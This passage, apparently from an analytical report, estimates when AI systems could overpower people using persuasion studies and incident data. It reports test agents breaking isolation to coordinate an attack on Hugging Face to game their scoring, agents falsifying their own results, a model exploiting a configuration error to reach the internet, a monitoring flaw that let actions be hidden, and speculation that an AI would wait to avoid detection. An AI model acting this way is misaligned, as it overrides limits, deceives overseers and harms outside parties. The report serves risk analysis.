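METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that manages eight-hour tasks can do more than one that manages one-hour tasks, but it isn't necessarily eight times as strong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on hacking tasks and simulated attacks on computer networks. These tests are closer to a conflict than METR's, but the simulated networks often have no defenders who notice the attack and respond.

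Persuasion offers a more direct comparison between people and AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the AI's effect by the human persuaders' effect.

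| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points | AI's effect as a multiple of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

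The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had time to research them and competed for cash prizes. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In another experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did. So within one kind of contest, *s* ranges from 1 to more than 3, depending on the people, the outcome and the limits on the AI.

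Speed explains much of the difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from supplying more information, because the advantage disappeared when they limited the AI to human speed and length. People could therefore lower *s* by controlling how a model communicates, without making it less capable.

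An AI system could also hold many conversations at once. If their effects add, 10,000 instances that are each 2.7 times as persuasive as a volunteer can match 27,000 volunteers. In an election campaign, the number of instances could matter far more than how persuasive each one is.

None of these tests measures power. In the persuasion experiments, participants had agreed to the conversation, and nobody argued the other side to them. A persuasive AI might win over voters and still be unable to keep its own computers running. The time and hacking tests measure skills that a system might use to gain power, but not whether people would let it use them or how they could respond.

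### How many instances act together

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how large *m* can be. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on how well they could exploit flaws in software. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some found that they could exchange messages through a system for installing software. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for clues about how the test was scored.

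Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The table shows what a million people could match if *m* were each of these numbers, with 20,000 used for "tens of thousands".

| Agents counted | *m* | Highest *s* at *p* = 0.5 | Highest *s* at *p* = 1 |
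|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in the attack | 700 | 38 | 1,429 |
| Used the message board | 1,200 | 29 | 833 |
| Were running | 20,000 | 7 | 50 |

At *p* = 1, the limit changes almost thirtyfold depending on whether we count the agents that joined the attack or all the agents running. The number that joined is the right one for the attack itself, but the number running may be more relevant for predicting a future conflict, because nearly all the agents that knew about the attack took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90 per cent joined. Most of the other running agents had apparently never found the board. Awareness therefore limited the coalition, as in the alliance simulation by Gavrilets and colleagues. Among people, what they could lose by joining would probably limit it too.

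The agents also overcame a collective action problem. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test but gave the others useful information. One agent acted as a coordinator and appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer.

It's much less clear how much having this many agents helped. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. But by 13 July the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the test, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them. The incident therefore gives a value for *m* but not for the exponent.

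It also shows that *m* can change quickly. More agents joined the board after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at once, including every attack coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity fell sharply. The investigators don't know why so many stopped.

### What the pauses show about people

OpenAI's reactions provide some data about the human side. In August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release while it made its research systems more secure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold.

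OpenAI stopped a longer list of activities in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, and training of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI now trains them with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access.

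OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes a review that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published on 22 October. The reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards in live use, but they had not verified the repairs.

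These pauses show that a developer will sometimes act quickly and accept some lost time. Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of that used by the models being monitored, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The company is therefore willing to devote at least this much to safety, and might devote more if the danger were larger.

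They provide much less information about *n*. OpenAI could stop its own models without anyone else's help, and nothing suggests that the models resisted the pauses. If a developer lost control of its models, or didn't want to stop them, other people would have to notice and act. They could depend heavily on the developer to find out. OpenAI, for example, has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, following its own review. To measure the human response, it would be useful to record how many of those organisations had already noticed the activity, how long each took to act, and what it gave up by acting.

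Governments and companies could also collect such data from exercises. For example, they could simulate an AI system spreading through several companies' computers and count how many companies disconnected their computers within an hour, a day and a week. People are probably more willing to disconnect computers in an exercise than when they would lose real customers by doing so, so the results would set an upper limit on *n*.

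### Why an estimate could mislead

Both *s* and the exponent depend on the kind of conflict. The exponent varies because thousands of people can search for security flaws in parallel but can't all negotiate one agreement. Estimating a separate threshold for each kind of conflict would be more useful than estimating a single average, because an AI system might need to win only one of them. It would also be useful to estimate how much a victory in one would help in the others.

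Tests can also understate what AI systems can do. Some of the hacking tasks in the July test were impossible by mistake, so an agent that failed them wasn't necessarily weak. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed whatever they could achieve together. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the results of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the records examined. These falsifications were small, but the researchers couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

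Researchers also study how well a weaker supervisor can oversee a stronger AI as the gap in ability grows. Their results could give thresholds for supervision but not for open conflict.

An AI system might pass a threshold before anyone has measured it. Suppose that *s* doubles every six months and researchers know only that *p* is between 0.5 and 1. For a million people facing 10,000 instances, the threshold is then between 10 and 100. Crossing that range would take *s* about 20 months, during which nobody would know whether people could still win. For a million people facing a single system, the range is 1,000 to a million, and crossing it would take five years.

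The change could also happen suddenly, without a new model. If *p* is 1 and a company runs 10,000 copies instead of 1,000, the limit falls to a tenth of what it was. Testing models before release would miss this unless someone also tracked how many copies were running and whether they could communicate.

Incidents might give a warning, but nobody can count on them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last. An AI system that wanted power and knew people could still stop it would have good reason to wait, so a long period without incidents wouldn't show that the threshold was far away.
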